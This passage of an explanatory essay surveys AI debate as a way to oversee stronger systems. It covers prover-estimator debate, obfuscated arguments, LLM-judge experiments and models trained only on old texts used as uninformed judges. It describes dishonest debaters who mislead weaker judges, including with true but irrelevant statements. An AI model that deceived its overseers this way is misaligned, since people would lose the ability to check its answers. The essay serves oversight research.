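People can also have two learners argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, a method called AI debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system writes a long computer program and the other claims that one of its functions returns a wrong value. They trace the function until they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up without understanding the program.

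This can save a lot of work. If each round halves the disputed part, two debaters can narrow a calculation of a million steps to a single step in 20 rounds. An opponent could have helped Clairaut by pointing to his faulty approximation, but only if the opponent knew which step was wrong.

Sometimes neither side knows which claim in an argument is false. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and divides her argument into 1,000 claims, each stating that no factor lies in a certain range. Bob runs a quick test that detects non-prime numbers without finding their factors, and learns that one of Alice's claims is false. He can't find out which one without factoring the number, which he has no practical way to do. Under the original rules he has to challenge a particular claim, so he will almost certainly challenge a true one and lose. In this case the judge could run the quick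 test too, but many arguments have no such shortcut. Researchers call an argument like Alice's an *obfuscated argument*, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In their own protocol, Alice, the *prover*, still divides up her argument, but Bob, the *estimator*, now only gives each part a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If she can't find a bad one, Bob wins. For the 600-digit number, he could give every range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is far off.

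Some correct arguments also fail under these rules. Suppose Alice's argument depends on 1,000 steps, all true. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the chance that they all hold is only 37%. Alice has little to object to, because each of his probabilities is almost exactly right. If she instead presents 1,000 independent tests and needs only half of them to succeed, her conclusion is nearly certain even when Bob gives each test just 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the conclusion much.

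They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, using computing power comparable to hers. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can find a stable argument. The protocol therefore limits false acceptances but allows some false rejections, which makes sense when acting on a wrong answer would be dangerous. It suits theoretical physics less well, because a derivation is often a long chain of exact steps. Lean would handle such a chain better if somebody could write it in Lean.

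Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in the July 2026 version that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by how they had defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it.

The proof assumes that people can judge the smallest parts of an argument. If a theory's terms have no counterpart in human language, dividing the argument may only produce smaller parts that people cannot judge. The proof also assumes that a checker with access to human judgement could verify a proof of the right answer in limited time, whether that answer is yes or no. Gradwohl and Shmaya's theory of a person with two rankings probably falls outside the proof's guarantee, because its errors may have no short proof. Christiano and colleagues thought that debate would not solve their problem even if it worked perfectly, since a predictor could still contain knowledge that the debaters had failed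 to put into human terms.

### Judges who lack the answer

There seems to be no published experiment in which judges with limited knowledge had to tell a true unfamiliar theory from a false one. The closest is described in *Writeup*, a report on debates between people, and used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* that ranged from mechanics to relativity. One expert defended the right answer to each puzzle and another defended a clearly worse one. The goal was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. But accepted physics settles these puzzles, so the judges had to recognise a misuse of a theory rather than choose between two theories.

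Later experiments often used language models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in experiments of this kind, but the experiments used standard questions rather than new theories.

In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges could have a fact-checker rule on statements they selected, but the ruling sometimes led them to a worse verdict. In about 80% of such cases with the smaller of two judge models, the model had picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and taken it as support for the whole argument. In about 60% of the larger model's cases, the fact-checker had marked a roughly true statement by the honest debater as false. A judge of theories could easily make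 the smaller model's mistake, because a wrong theory of gravity can contain many true statements about falling stones.

A judge should also be free to reject both sides. In the earlier example of 1,000 theories, two survivors picked at random would both be wrong about 90% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave its judges this option, and in one published transcript the judge rejected both sides, with 95% confidence in each verdict.

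A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge is harder to find. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used prompts to assign a language model a belief and instruct it to rely only on that belief and the debate. But a model trained on text about relativity still has that information after being told to ignore it.

### Models that have read only old texts

A model trained only on old texts would not have the information. The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* proposed building such models and testing how surprising special relativity is to them, or whether they can complete the theory from hints. The training data must contain nothing later than the chosen date, which is difficult to ensure because modern information can slip in, for instance through catalogue notes attached to old documents.

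Several such models now exist. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on texts from before 1931. When asked about 2026, it predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days. General relativity dates from 1915, so talkie could serve as an uninformed judge only of theories from after 1930.

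GPT-1900 has an earlier cutoff. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developers trained it to reason about why nineteenth-century physics cannot explain certain observations, such as radioactive decay and the way light knocks electrons out of metal. This exercise involves finding fault with an old theory, not choosing between possible successors. The choice of observations is also a large hint, because physicists now know these were the ones that mattered.

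*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measured surprise instead, as the average number of bits a model needs to record each byte of text. A model with a 1913 cutoff needed 1.235 bits for earlier texts and 1.604 for later ones, an increase of 30%. Llama 3.1, with a 2023 cutoff, showed an increase of 42%, although physics has changed far less since 2023 than it did after 1913. Surprise is also a poor guide to truth, since a false theory in familiar words may produce less of it than a true one in new words.

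In a more direct test, researchers could ask the model with the 1913 cutoff to choose between Einstein's wrong equations of 1913 and his correct ones of 1915. They would give it the measurements of Mercury available at the time and have two modern systems argue over the equations. One choice would show little, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Ten pairs of theories would be better, since guessing gets all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. The model has about 7 billion parameters and may not be able to follow the mathematics, so if it failed, researchers would learn little about how a good physicist would have done.
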